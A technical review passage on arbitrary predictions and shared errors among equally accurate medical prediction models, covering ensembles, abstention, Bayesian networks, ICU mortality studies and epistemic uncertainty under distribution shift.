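In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues trained 1,500 neural networks to classify five kinds of image: blood cells, abdominal CT scans, breast ultrasounds, retinal scans and chest X-rays. They trained 50 networks for each of the 20 combinations of task and network architecture, and another 500 to compare a small and a large version of one architecture.

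The 50 networks in a combination were trained on the same images and labels with the same settings, and differed at the start only in the random weights of their last layer, which turns image features into a diagnosis. Lockfisch and colleagues made each one by taking a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, replacing its last layer, and then training the whole network. Varying only these weights is a narrower source of variation than the seeds in Miller and Blume's experiments, which also changed the order of the training patients.

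The networks still gave conflicting labels to some images, ranging from 1.2% of blood cells with the ConvNeXt architecture to 50% of breast ultrasounds with EfficientNetB2. These figures include every image on which at least one of the 50 networks differed from the rest. Two networks picked at random disagreed on only 0.4% of the blood cells and 10.6% of the ultrasounds. Adding more networks could raise the 1.2% and 50% figures but never lower them, so the ultrasound figure partly reflects the decision to train 50 networks.

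### A tolerance set by a significance test

Lockfisch and colleagues used the Clopper-Pearson interval to decide which networks were equally good. This interval is the range of true error rates compatible with an observed number of errors, calculated exactly from the binomial distribution. They calculated the 95% interval for the network with the fewest errors and kept every other network whose interval overlapped it.

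The ultrasound test set has only 156 images. The best network with the ResNet50 architecture misclassified 15 of them (9.6%), and its interval extends to about 15%. The interval for a network with 33 errors (21.2%) starts at about 15% and just overlaps the best network's, but the interval for one with 34 errors does not. The tolerance is therefore about 12 percentage points. On the 78 validation images, which developers use to compare models before the final test, the best network made four errors and the tolerance was nearly 17 points. The widest accuracy gap the study reports, 16 points, is within the tolerance only for this smaller set. With 8,825 CT images, the tolerance was about 1 point.

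Only two of the 1,000 networks in the main experiment fell outside the tolerance. That result depends heavily on the number of test images, because failing to show that two networks differ in accuracy is not evidence that they are equally accurate.

The overlap rule is also more lenient than it needs to be. Two 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference between the error rates is statistically significant, and the rule does not account for both networks having classified the same images. McNemar's test does, by using only the images that one network classified correctly and the other did not. Suppose one network makes 15 errors and another makes 33. Even if they have no errors in common, which is the least favourable case for the test, the difference is significant, with a p-value of about 0.01. The overlap rule would still keep the weaker network. A tolerance based on the uncertainty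 in a single model's loss has the same fault.

Lockfisch and colleagues used McNemar's test to check which networks were about as accurate as the best one on the test images. Of the other 49 networks in each group, only 20 ResNet50 networks for ultrasound and 6 ConvNeXt networks for CT did not differ significantly from the best. These counts are probably too low, because part of the best network's lead is due to luck on those particular images. When they instead compared the others with the first network they had trained, which was not chosen for its test results, the counts rose to 37 for ultrasound and 33 for CT. They do not report how many images would still have conflicting labels within these smaller sets, so an unknown part of the 50% comes from weaker networks.

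The comparison of network sizes also suggests that some of the disagreement was avoidable. On ultrasounds, the larger network raised average accuracy from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share of images on which all 50 networks agreed rose by 12.8 percentage points. The larger network had a similar effect on retinal scans. In the other three tasks, accuracy and agreement hardly changed.

### Answering only when every network agrees

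Lockfisch and colleagues then grouped networks into ensembles of two, five or ten. An ensemble gave an answer only if all its networks agreed, and otherwise referred the image to a human expert. The ensembles' answers were correct more often than those of a single network.

The cost is the number of unanswered cases. For ultrasounds with EfficientNetB2, an ensemble of two would answer about 89% of the images, and an ensemble of all 50 would answer half. Suppose that 90% of all the networks a hospital might train would call a certain tumour benign. An ensemble of $k$ such networks is unanimous with probability

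$$0.9^k + 0.1^k,$$

which is 82% for two members, 59% for five and 35% for ten. Whether this patient gets an answer at all then depends on which networks the hospital happened to train, so part of the arbitrariness has moved from the diagnosis to the decision to abstain.

Contradictory answers almost disappear. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the chance that two ensembles of ten models are unanimous for opposite answers is at most $2 \times (1/4)^{10}$, or about two in a million. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021), an earlier study of abstention, trained 24 ensembles in each of ten runs and found no disagreement between them.

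Chest X-rays show the limit of this approach. Each network classified five findings, such as an enlarged heart, as present or absent. ResNet50 networks were wrong about 17% of the time, but two of them disagreed only 3.3% of the time. When two networks disagree, exactly one is wrong, so disagreements account for only 1.6 of each network's 17 percentage points of error. Both networks were wrong together 15.4% of the time. Giving no answer when they disagreed would reduce the error rate only from 17% to 15.9%.

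Lockfisch and colleagues report that some X-ray errors persisted across all the networks, and attribute them to systematic biases. They did not trace the cause, but one possibility is the training labels. Some findings were labeled uncertain, and the researchers counted these as present for three conditions, including fluid around the lungs, and as absent for the rest. All 50 networks were trained on labels that followed this rule, so changing the starting weights of the last layer could not reveal an error in the rule.

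### Five algorithms and covid-19 deaths

Different algorithms might share fewer errors than 50 copies of one network. Magalhães and Chiavegatto Filho (2026), in *Predictive divergence in machine learning models for clinical mortality risk*, compared five algorithms on about 4,400 adults with covid-19 in five Brazilian hospitals, 28% of whom died. Four of the algorithms combine many decision trees, and the fifth, TabPFN, is a neural network already trained to work with tables of data. All five used the same 22 predictors: age, sex, vital signs and blood tests.

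The five algorithms had AUCs of 0.85 or 0.86, but their predicted risks differed considerably. The squared correlation between the predictions of any two algorithms was between 0.56 and 0.80. After converting the risks into predictions of death or survival, Magalhães and Chiavegatto Filho found that 66.5% of the test patients were classified correctly by all five algorithms and 11.5% were misclassified by all five. The algorithms therefore agreed on 78% of patients and were wrong about roughly one in seven of them.

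For the remaining 22% of patients, between one and four of the five algorithms were wrong. The five algorithms' average error rate must therefore be between 15.9% and 29.1%, and the errors common to all five made up between 40% and 72% of it. A doctor who reviewed only the patients on whom the algorithms disagreed would miss these shared errors.

The algorithms did not necessarily give one patient in nine the wrong risk, because a correct risk can still lead to a wrong prediction. If five models all correctly give a patient a 30% risk of death and the cut-off is 50%, they all predict survival, and the study counts five errors if the patient dies. Chance could account for the whole 11.5%. If the scores of patients who die and patients who survive follow normal distributions with equal spread, a perfectly calibrated model with an AUC of 0.86 would misclassify about 18% of these patients. The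 one-in-seven figure therefore mixes chance with shared error in unknown proportions.

Magalhães and Chiavegatto Filho compared the patients all five algorithms misclassified with those all five classified correctly, and found differences in age, breathing rate and several blood tests. Chance would also produce such differences, because patients at medium risk are the hardest to classify and differ from the rest in these same measurements.

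The study's design gives better reasons to suspect shared error. Before training, the researchers duplicated records of patients who had died until deaths and survivals were equally common. This multiplied the odds of death in the training data by about 2.5, so a model that reproduces those odds accurately will estimate a risk of about 52% for a patient whose true risk is 30%. All five algorithms were trained on the same duplicated records, so they should all overestimate risk unless someone corrects their predictions afterwards. Without that correction, at a cut-off of 50%, all five would predict death for the patient in the example and be wrong if the patient survived.

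The 22 predictors also did not include the hospital, although mortality ranged from 6.9% in one hospital to 60.8% in another. Part of this gap exists because some hospitals had older or sicker patients, differences the predictors can capture. If the rest comes from differences in care or admission policy, all five algorithms will underestimate risk in some hospitals and overestimate it in others. The doctor knows which hospital the patient is in, but cannot tell from the algorithms' agreement that the hospital affects the patient's risk.

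### How a shared error becomes chance

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) explain in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* that the usual way of dividing uncertainty into noise and ignorance has no separate category for a bias that all the models share. It counts variation between models as ignorance, and the shared bias ends up in the estimate of noise.

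They demonstrate this with simulated data in which the true curve has sharp bends on the left, where there is almost no noise. A deep ensemble of ten networks smoothed over the bends. The networks all made nearly the same mistake, so they disagreed little. Each network also estimated the noise from the distance between its predictions and the data. Because the predictions were wrong, that estimate was much too high, and the ensemble counted a correctable error as irreducible noise.

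The same thing can happen with a yes-or-no outcome. In the earlier example, the surgical patients had an average risk of 0.12. A quarter had poor kidney function and a risk of 0.30, and the rest had a risk of 0.06. Suppose five models use kidney function as a predictor, but a fault in the software that exported the training records marked every patient's kidney function as normal. The models cannot learn its effect, and for an otherwise typical patient they give risks of 0.11, 0.115, 0.12, 0.125 and 0.13.

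The table applies the earlier formula for splitting the variance of an outcome to these patients.

| Part of the variance | According to the five models | With correct kidney data |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.10555 | 0.0948 |
| Ignorance of the risk | 0.00005 | 0.0108 |
| Total | 0.1056 | 0.1056 |

The models' predictions differ with a standard deviation of 0.007. The risks hidden by the faulty records vary with a standard deviation of 0.104, about 15 times as large, and the calculation attributes nearly all of that variation to chance. A patient with poor kidney function would see a reassuringly narrow range of 0.11 to 0.13 when the actual risk is 0.30.

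If the researchers had omitted kidney function, 0.12 would be correct for patients who match on the other predictors, and a statistician could fairly call the remaining uncertainty irreducible. But that answer is of little use to a surgeon who can reduce the uncertainty by ordering a kidney test.

The correction methods described earlier would not find the fault. Roth and colleagues' procedure starts from patients on whom two models disagree, and here there are none. Recalibration would not help either, because complications occur in 12% of the patients whose predicted risk is about 0.12. To find the fault, someone would have to obtain the real kidney results for a sample of patients and compare the two groups.

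Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds and assessing bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge. This is good advice for competent models that share data, but it is less reliable when some of the models are bad, because their faults can also make the spread too wide, as they did for the patients with suspected thrombosis.

### Errors that disagreement finds

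A warning system can still be useful without catching everything. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, tested such a system on a commercial product that looks for bleeding in the brain and is cleared by the US regulator. They trained five other networks with different architectures for the same task and compared their answers with the product's on 2,919 head CT scans.

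| Other five networks | Product right | Product wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree with the product | 1,479 | 138 | 8.5% |
| At least one disagrees | 848 | 454 | 34.9% |

Disagreement flagged 454 of the product's 592 errors, or 77%. Radiologists would have to review 1,302 scans, 45% of the total, to find them, and about two in three of the flags would be false alarms. Fang and colleagues therefore suggest less sensitive flagging rules for some cases, particularly where bleeding is rare. In the 138 errors without a flag, the bleeding was usually very slight, or something else on the scan closely resembled it.

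This is much better than the chest X-ray result, where disagreement between two networks would reveal only about a tenth of each one's errors. The comparison is inexact because six models have more chances to disagree than two. But the networks that checked the product also differed from it in architecture, and presumably in training data, while the X-ray networks differed only in the starting weights of one layer.

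Models with different architectures can still make the same errors if their training data have the same gap. In *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, Kutlu, Çolak and Akbulut (2026) trained three very different types of network to outline liver tumours, all on scans of the same 103 patients. When tested on 133 patients from other sources, the three networks failed on the same people. The training scans contained almost no small tumours, and the networks missed small tumours in roughly two of three cases. Kutlu and colleagues found that a network's own confidence was still a useful warning in these cases, but disagreement with a second architecture was not.

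Systems from different developers can also make the same errors. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven leading AI systems that interpret text and images, using 32 unusual cases from real patients. In 11 cases, all seven failed. On nine of 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems chose the same wrong option, and six of the seven recommended the same operation for a patient who needed none. The benchmark consists of difficult cases, so its failure rate is a poor guide to ordinary practice, but the shared errors are good evidence that a second company's system may repeat the first one's mistake.

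### When disagreement equals error

There is also a theoretical argument for trusting disagreement. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) found that two networks often disagree about as frequently as each is wrong. In one experiment with everyday photographs, networks that differed only in their starting weights were wrong on 33.7% of the test images and disagreed on 30.7%. If this held generally, a hospital could estimate a model's error rate without knowing any diagnoses.

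Jiang and colleagues prove that the two rates are equal, on average over training runs, when the networks' votes are calibrated. This means that if a share $q$ of all networks that the training procedure could produce would say "yes" to certain images, the answer really is "yes" for a share $q$ of those images. The proof for a yes-or-no question takes three steps:

1. Take the images for which a share $q$ of the networks say "yes". Two networks picked at random disagree if one says "yes" and the other "no", which has probability $q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$.
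2. Because the votes are calibrated, the right answer is "yes" for a share $q$ of these images, and a random network gets them wrong with probability $1-q$. The right answer is "no" for the other $1-q$, and it gets those wrong with probability $q$. Its error rate is therefore also $2q(1-q)$.
3. This is true for every value of $q$, so it is true for all the images together.

If $q = 0.9$, both rates are 18%. If $q = 1$, both are zero, so if the votes are calibrated, every unanimous answer is correct. Because the theorem assumes calibration, it rules out shared error and cannot be evidence that such error is rare.

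Lockfisch and colleagues cite this result and assume that their networks meet its condition. Their own figures for ResNet50 suggest otherwise.

| Task | Average error | Disagreement between two networks |
|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Abdominal CT | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Breast ultrasound | 16.1% | 10.0% |
| Retinal scans | 11.7% | 5.4% |
| Chest X-rays | About 17% | 3.3% |

The disagreement rate is lower than the error rate in every task, and on chest X-rays it is only about a fifth as high. In the covid-19 study, two algorithms picked at random would disagree on 8.8% to 13.2% of patients, while the average error rate was at least 15.9%.

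Models can also agree and be wrong about future events even when their risk estimates are correct. If every model correctly gives a group of patients a 30% risk of death, every model predicts that all of them will survive, yet 30% die. Disagreement is then zero and the error rate is 30%, because the risks are calibrated but the yes-or-no predictions are not. It is therefore more plausible that disagreement equals the error rate for images with a clear right answer than for deaths or heart attacks.

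Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular. To check whether the votes are calibrated on new patients, researchers need the diagnoses, and with those they can count the errors directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this, but think calibration may be a safe assumption for cases like those in the training data. Kirsch and Gal tested an ensemble of 25 networks and found that its calibration worsened as disagreement increased, even on images like those it was trained on. They also confirmed that error rose almost in a straight line with disagreement. Disagreement may therefore rank groups of cases by difficulty quite well without giving their error rates.

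The equality also applies only to averages. Jiang and colleagues note that many individual images have more disagreement than error, many others have more error than disagreement, and the two kinds roughly cancel out. For a patient whose image is in the second group, disagreement understates the risk of error.

### Checking the cases on which models agree

Shared error is easier to measure cleanly on questions with a known answer than on deaths from covid-19, because chance does not affect which answer is right. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) asked a small language model each question from a set of medical exams eight times. All eight answers agreed for 746 questions (59% of the total), and 100 of these unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. Eight answers from one model vary less than answers from eight models, so this is a hard test for any method based on agreement.

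Wang and colleagues then tested whether the unanimous answers would change under challenge. They retrieved documents that supported other options, showed them to the model and asked again. Across their tests, wrong answers changed 14.0% to 26.5% of the time, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% for correct ones, so most wrong answers stayed the same. By combining this test with a check on whether the eight explanations supported one another, they could answer 55% of the unanimous questions with an error rate of 9.0%, down from 13.4%.

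A hospital can measure the errors its models share more directly by having experts review a random sample of the cases on which the models agree. In Fang and colleagues' data, a radiologist who reread a random 200 of the 1,617 scans on which the models were unanimous would find about 17 errors on average. That count would give a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 13% for the error rate among all 1,617. Reviewing only the disputed scans, as most abstention rules propose, would leave that rate unknown.

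For predicted risks, the equivalent check is to compare predictions with outcomes among patients on whom the models agree, grouped by a variable that the models did not use. Suppose that all five covid-19 algorithms gave 200 patients in each of two hospitals a risk of about 20%, and that 20 died in one hospital and 80 in the other. Counting deaths by hospital would reveal a fourfold difference in risk that all five algorithms had missed.

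## Intensive care records, Bayesian networks and unfamiliar patients

Models are especially likely to share errors about patients unlike those in the training data, because training never corrected their predictions for such patients. Ideally, the models would disagree more about these patients. To test whether they do, researchers have used two public databases of intensive care records: MIMIC-III, from a hospital in Boston, and eICU, from hospitals across the United States.

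### Two hundred copies of one network

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks trained separately, usually on the same data with different random seeds, and used together. An early application to intensive care deaths was *Analyzing the Role of Model Uncertainty for Electronic Health Records* (2019), in which Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues trained 200 networks on MIMIC-III. The networks used each patient's drugs, laboratory results and clinical notes, grouped by day, to predict whether the patient would die in hospital. They had identical settings, so only the seed could make them differ.

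On test patients, the networks' AUCs averaged 0.862, with a standard deviation of 0.003. An AUC tolerance of 0.02 would keep nearly all the networks. Their calibration was also similar, but for some patients their predicted risks differed by as much as 57.5 percentage points. That figure comes from one of the most extreme patients, and the disagreement was smaller for most others, particularly those who survived.

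Dusenberry and colleagues then gave each network its own treatment threshold, chosen so that the network would flag 70% of the patients who died. This is fairer than using one threshold for every network, because a hospital whose network predicted high risks across the board could raise its threshold. Even with separate thresholds, the networks produced the same decision for some patients and different decisions for others.

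The networks had nearly equal overall accuracy, but they also differed in how well they predicted deaths among men and women. Networks that did better for men tended to do worse for women, with a correlation of −0.44 across the 200 networks. If a hospital had picked one network by its overall score, chance would have determined which sex got the better predictions.

### Weights with a distribution

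Training an ordinary network gives each weight a single value. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for some or all of its weights instead. The exact posterior is far too complicated to calculate for millions of weights, so Dusenberry and colleagues approximated it with a separate normal distribution $q$ for each weight. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations to minimise

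$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big) - \mathrm{E}_q\big[\ln p(y \mid X, w)\big].$$

The first term measures how far the distributions have moved from the prior $p(w)$, and the second rewards a good fit to the training outcomes $y$ given the patients' records $X$. To predict a patient's risk, the analyst runs the network repeatedly (200 times here), each time with a new set of weights drawn from the fitted distributions. The predictions vary because these distributions have some width, whereas those of a deep ensemble vary because training started and finished in different places. The approximation treats the weights as independent, which tends to make the distributions too narrow.

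Dusenberry and colleagues built five Bayesian versions that differed in which weights had distributions. The version that performed best on MIMIC-III had distributions only for its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word, drug or test. The table compares the average predictions of this version, the version with distributions for all weights, and the deep ensemble.

| Method | AUC, MIMIC-III | AUC, eICU | Log loss, MIMIC-III | Log loss, eICU |
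|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.864 | 0.787 | 0.205 | 0.244 |
| Bayesian embeddings | 0.861 | 0.773 | 0.206 | 0.162 |
| Fully Bayesian | 0.855 | 0.782 | 0.210 | 0.154 |

They report that every Bayesian version matched or beat the ensemble on log loss. The strongest support for this is the ensemble's log loss of 0.244 on eICU, which may be a misprint. It is exactly 0.1000 higher than the ensemble's log loss on validation patients, while the log loss of the five Bayesian versions rose by only 0.009 to 0.017. On MIMIC-III, the ensemble had the lowest log loss.

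The Bayesian network needed only 7.2 million parameters, compared with about 1.2 billion for 200 separate networks. The evidence that the two methods gave the same patient a similar spread is limited to a visual comparison of the predicted risks for four patients. Even a perfect match would not show that either spread had the right width.

The embeddings do show that the Bayesian method gives wider distributions when data are scarce. Common words in the notes, such as "the" and "and", had the narrowest distributions, and words that appeared only a few hundred times had much wider ones. When a word has few examples, the fit term has little influence, so the word's distribution stays close to the prior.

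Disagreement also rose with age, possibly because the death rate did too. As in the mammogram data, the same difference in log-odds produces a wider range of probabilities around a medium risk than around a low one, so the rise does not necessarily mean the networks had less information about older patients.

### Who gets onto the list

Some hospitals use predicted risks only to rank patients, because a care manager can call only a limited number of them. Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues studied this use in *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning* (2022). They used the records of 1.6 million people at Stanford, mostly to predict emergency admissions within 30 days, and trained each type of model ten times on the same data with different random seeds.

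They compared the resulting rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of patient pairs that two models put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.931 means the two models put about 3.4% of pairs in opposite orders.

| Outcome and model | Kendall's tau | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency admission, logistic regression | 0.965 | 1.8% |
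| Emergency admission, one network | 0.931 | 3.4% |
| Emergency admission, average of ten networks | 0.980 | 1.0% |
| Diabetes admission, logistic regression | 0.906 | 4.7% |
| Diabetes admission, one network | 0.588 | 20.6% |

The diabetes models had only 701 admissions to learn from, among 5 million monthly predictions. The small number of admissions can't be the whole explanation, because the networks for chronic lung disease had a tau of 0.954 with 1,228 admissions among a similar number of predictions.

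A high tau is weak evidence that the networks would give a care manager the same short list. Nearly all patients rank far below the top, and swapping the patients in 30th and 40th place hardly changes tau. Lopez-Martinez and colleagues found that shorter lists overlapped less. Among the 30 patients each network ranked at highest risk of an emergency admission, the share of women varied between networks by about 10 percentage points, or three people.

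Averaging ten networks halved this variation and left the AUC at 0.911. This is a clear improvement for anyone who wants the same list after retraining, but it does not show that the list contains the right people.

### Groups left out of training

*Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) tested whether the uncertainty of several kinds of model, trained on MIMIC-III and eICU, rises for unfamiliar patients. The models predicted death in hospital from 588 summaries of 14 measurements, such as heart rate and blood pH, taken in the first 48 hours of intensive care. They included deep ensembles, Bayesian networks and Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off parts of one network each time it makes a prediction.

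The researchers used AUC to measure how well each method's uncertainty separated unfamiliar patients from familiar ones. As before, an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

In their first test, they corrupted the data by multiplying one randomly chosen measurement summary by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 for every test patient. For most methods, the detection score fell below 0.5 and got worse as the values became more extreme.

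For example, suppose five logistic models give a measurement coefficients between 0.8 and 1.2, and a patient's value is 1. The models predict risks from 0.69 to 0.77. If a recording error turns the 1 into 10, the log-odds range from 8 to 12 and every predicted risk is above 0.999. The predicted risks are now almost identical, but the spread in log-odds is ten times as large, so measuring it would reveal the error.

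In the second test, the researchers left a group of patients out of training and checked whether the models' predictions were more uncertain for those patients. The table gives the approximate AUCs of the ordinary networks and their ensembles for predicting deaths in MIMIC-III.

| Group left out | AUC for deaths | Did the uncertainty identify the group? |
|---|---|---|
| Planned admissions | 0.88 | No |
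| Black patients | 0.85 | No |
| Acute kidney failure | 0.78 | No |
| Emergency and urgent admissions | 0.74 | No |
| Newborns | 0.35 | Yes |

Newborns differ from adults in almost every way, and an AUC of 0.35 means the models tended to rank them in the wrong order. The warning worked for newborns, where it was most needed, but failed for emergency admissions, even though the models also did clearly worse on them than on ordinary test patients, for whom the AUC was 0.85.

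Ulmer and colleagues treat every undetected group as a failure, which is too strict if the aim is to measure uncertainty about risk. The models ranked planned admissions and Black patients by risk at least as well as they ranked ordinary test patients, so low uncertainty about these groups may have been reasonable. Leaving out emergency admissions removed 87% of the training patients, so some of the poor performance in that test could come from the small sample that remained.

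For the third test, they trained on one database and treated the other as unfamiliar. Patients from the two databases barely overlap when plotted together, but most methods again failed to tell them apart reliably, and the few good results disappeared when the databases were swapped. The models still ranked patients well in the unfamiliar database, with AUCs of about 0.87 for the networks. However, a model can rank patients well and still predict the wrong level of risk. When Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, tested regressions trained at some US hospitals on patients from others, the median calibration slope was 0.85, which means the predicted risks were typically too extreme.

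Simple models of what the training patients look like did better than disagreement on the corrupted data and on the change of database. They measure how unusual a record is rather than predict death, so they can find a misplaced decimal point more directly. They also did poorly on many of the patient groups, whose records were mixed in among everyone else's.

### Stress tests and newer methods

Networks that score equally on ordinary test data can differ in performance when the data change. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed this with stress tests, which change the test data in ways that could happen in practice. For acute kidney injury, they shifted the recorded times of events and removed some laboratory tests. A network may have learned when doctors order a test as well as what the result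 means, and the two are hard to separate in the original records. For medical images, they tested networks on retinal photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data, and compared performance on different skin types. Performance varied more between networks on the stress tests than on the usual test patients.

Ulmer and colleagues measured the spread of risks for each patient, while D'Amour and colleagues compared the networks' performance over whole groups, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. D'Amour and colleagues showed that equally accurate networks can rely on different cues, and that a change in the data can expose this. If every network had relied on the time of the test, all of them would have failed together, and their agreement would have hidden the error.

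Recent work has not found a method that consistently detects unfamiliar data by disagreement. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) compares deep ensembles and dropout with BatchEnsemble, an ensemble that uses fewer computing resources because its members share most of their weights. On breast cancer data with test cases from the tails of the distribution, all three methods predicted equally well but gave different estimates of epistemic uncertainty, with BatchEnsemble's the highest. On two non-medical datasets, the largest estimates came from the deep ensemble and from dropout.

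Unfamiliar cases can also be detected without measuring disagreement between models. Xu, Wang and Fan (2026), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation under Distribution Shift via Difference Reconstruction*, reconstruct each eye image from two different layers of a glaucoma network and use the difference between the reconstructions as a sign that the image is unfamiliar. Their method detected images from other datasets better than the alternatives they tested. It gives no range of risks, so it could accompany a candidate set but not replace one. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) still uses disagreement as a reason to refer a scan to a radiologist, but warns that uncertainty estimates may become less reliable under distribution shift even if the network still ranks patients usefully.

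### More data of the same kind

Dusenberry and colleagues suggested that training on more patients similar to the one in question could reduce the disagreement. Young (2026) proves with a simple construction in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that this similarity matters.

Suppose that every patient in the training data is an adult. An unknown biological fact determines whether newborns with a certain condition all survive or all die, and the two possibilities are equally likely. Because this fact has no effect on adults, adding a million more adults to the data would not reduce the uncertainty about newborns, but observing the outcome of one newborn would resolve it.

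The uncertainty about newborns is epistemic, because knowing the biological fact would remove it. Researchers often define epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that shrinks as the training sample grows, but this uncertainty does not. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into the part that more of the same data would reduce and the part that only a different source of data can reduce.

Including a few newborns in the training data reduces the uncertainty only slowly. Suppose one in 10,000 training patients is a newborn, and 10% of newborns have the opposite outcome to the one the biological fact implies. Young's bound then implies that at least a quarter of the original uncertainty remains for training sets of up to about 7,800 patients.

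Ensemble disagreement can miss this uncertainty completely. The best single prediction for the newborn is 50%, and Young shows that networks trained well enough will all give it. This applies most directly to networks trained across many datasets or simulated problems, such as TabPFN in the covid-19 study. In Young's experiment with eight small networks, the true epistemic uncertainty was 0.368, on a scale where complete ignorance about a yes-or-no answer is 0.693. The ensemble's estimate fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end.

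### The scale of the starting weights

Young's other main result about ensembles applies to models that can fit the same training data exactly in many ways. It assumes noiseless outcomes and a linear model with weights $w$, which predicts $x^\top w$ for a patient with predictor values $x$. Each row of the matrix $X$ holds one training patient's predictor values, and $y$ holds the patients' outcomes.

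1. Each member of the ensemble starts from random weights $w_0$, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\alpha$.
2. Training reduces the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}\|Xw-y\|^2$ by moving against its gradient, $X^\top(Xw-y)$. This gradient is a weighted sum of the training patients' predictor values, so training can change the weights only in directions that those patients cover.
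3. Training stops when the model fits every patient exactly. In the covered directions, all members then have the same weights.
4. In the other directions, each member keeps its starting weights. If $P$ is the matrix that picks out the uncovered part of a new patient's predictors $x_*$, the variance of the members' predictions is $\alpha^2\|Px_*\|^2$.
5. A Bayesian analyst instead starts with a prior for the true weights, say a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\tau$. The data determine the weights in the covered directions and leave the prior unchanged in the rest. The posterior variance of the prediction is therefore $\tau^2\|Px_*\|^2$.
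6. The ratio of the ensemble's variance to the posterior variance is

$$\frac{\alpha^2\|Px_*\|^2}{\tau^2\|Px_*\|^2} = \left(\frac{\alpha}{\tau}\right)^2.$$

The patient's predictors cancel, so the ratio is the same for every patient who has any uncovered part. Training on more patients who cover the same directions would not change it. Young checked the ensemble formula with 256 linear models, 60 predictors and 20 training cases, varying the starting scale more than a hundredfold. The median error was 1.9%. The ensemble matched the posterior only when $\alpha$ equaled $\tau$.

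### A treatment that no training patient received

An example with two predictors shows what this means for a patient. The first is a score for general fitness, and the second is 1 if the patient is receiving a new treatment and 0 otherwise. Nobody in the training data received the treatment. To match Young's assumptions, suppose that researchers could observe each training patient's log-odds of death exactly, and that these always equal the negative of the fitness score.

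For example, a training patient might have a fitness score of 1, a treatment value of 0 and a log-odds of −1. A model that starts with weights of 0.3 for fitness and 0.1 for the treatment predicts a log-odds of 0.3, which is 1.3 too high. The gradient is 1.3 × 1 for the fitness weight and 1.3 × 0 for the treatment weight, so training lowers the fitness weight, eventually to −1, and leaves the treatment weight at 0.1 however many such patients it uses.

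Suppose a new patient has a fitness score of 2 and is receiving the treatment. In every model, fitness contributes −2 to the log-odds, which alone would give a risk of 0.12. Each model then adds the treatment weight it started with.

| Source of the spread | Standard deviation of the treatment weight | 95% range of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, $\alpha$ = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 to 0.14 |
| Ensemble, $\alpha$ = 1 | 1 | 0.02 to 0.49 |
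| Posterior, $\tau$ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 to 0.27 |
| Posterior, $\tau$ = 2 | 2 | 0.003 to 0.87 |

If the right prior has $\tau = 2$, the ensemble with $\alpha = 0.1$ underestimates the variance of the log-odds by a factor of 400. If the right prior has $\tau = 0.5$, the ensemble with $\alpha = 1$ overestimates the variance by a factor of four. All the models fit the training patients perfectly, so the analyst could not use any performance measure on similar patients to decide which range to use.

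The Bayesian ranges have no support from the data either. With ordinary predictors, the influence of the prior fades as the sample grows, but here the posterior for the treatment weight is just the prior. One advantage of a prior is that someone can defend or criticise it. A doctor who knows of trials of related treatments may have good reason to think an effect of 2 on the log-odds is implausible. Software developers, by contrast, choose a starting scale to make training work, and it expresses no belief about the treatment.

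This advantage disappears if analysts treat the prior as another setting to tune. Dusenberry and colleagues tuned the prior standard deviation between 0.135 and 1.0, along with settings such as the learning rate, and chose values from 0.149 to 0.292 for the different Bayesian versions. Data from validation patients at the same hospital can show which value predicts well for similar patients, but contain no information about a treatment that none of them received.

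Real networks differ from Young's linear model. Their weights interact, so learning about fitness can also change the predicted effect of the treatment. Developers often stop training early, and many add a penalty that pulls all weights towards zero. In the two-predictor example, even a small penalty would eventually shrink the treatment weight to almost nothing in every model, and all of them would give a risk close to 0.12. A hospital therefore could not use the factor $(\alpha/\tau)^2$ to correct a clinical network, but the spread in an uncovered direction still comes from how developers trained the networks.

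One possible remedy is to penalise each network for moving away from its own random starting point instead of from zero. If the starting points are drawn from the prior, the members of this anchored ensemble keep the prior's spread where the data provide no information. In Ulmer and colleagues' first test, anchored ensembles were among the few methods whose uncertainty responded sensibly to corrupted values, although they predicted deaths slightly less well. But Ulmer and colleagues set the prior's scale with a formula based on the size of each network layer, so the ensemble had a mathematical prior that did not draw on any judgement about which effects were medically plausible.

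### One network or the average

The spread also means something different depending on whether the doctor sees one model's prediction or the average. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, derive measures of uncertainty by splitting a model's expected loss into parts. For squared error, ignoring the part due to chance, this is the earlier split into squared bias and variance, but with the models in the set replacing refits on new samples. The expected error of a model picked at random is then the error of the average prediction plus the disagreement among the models.

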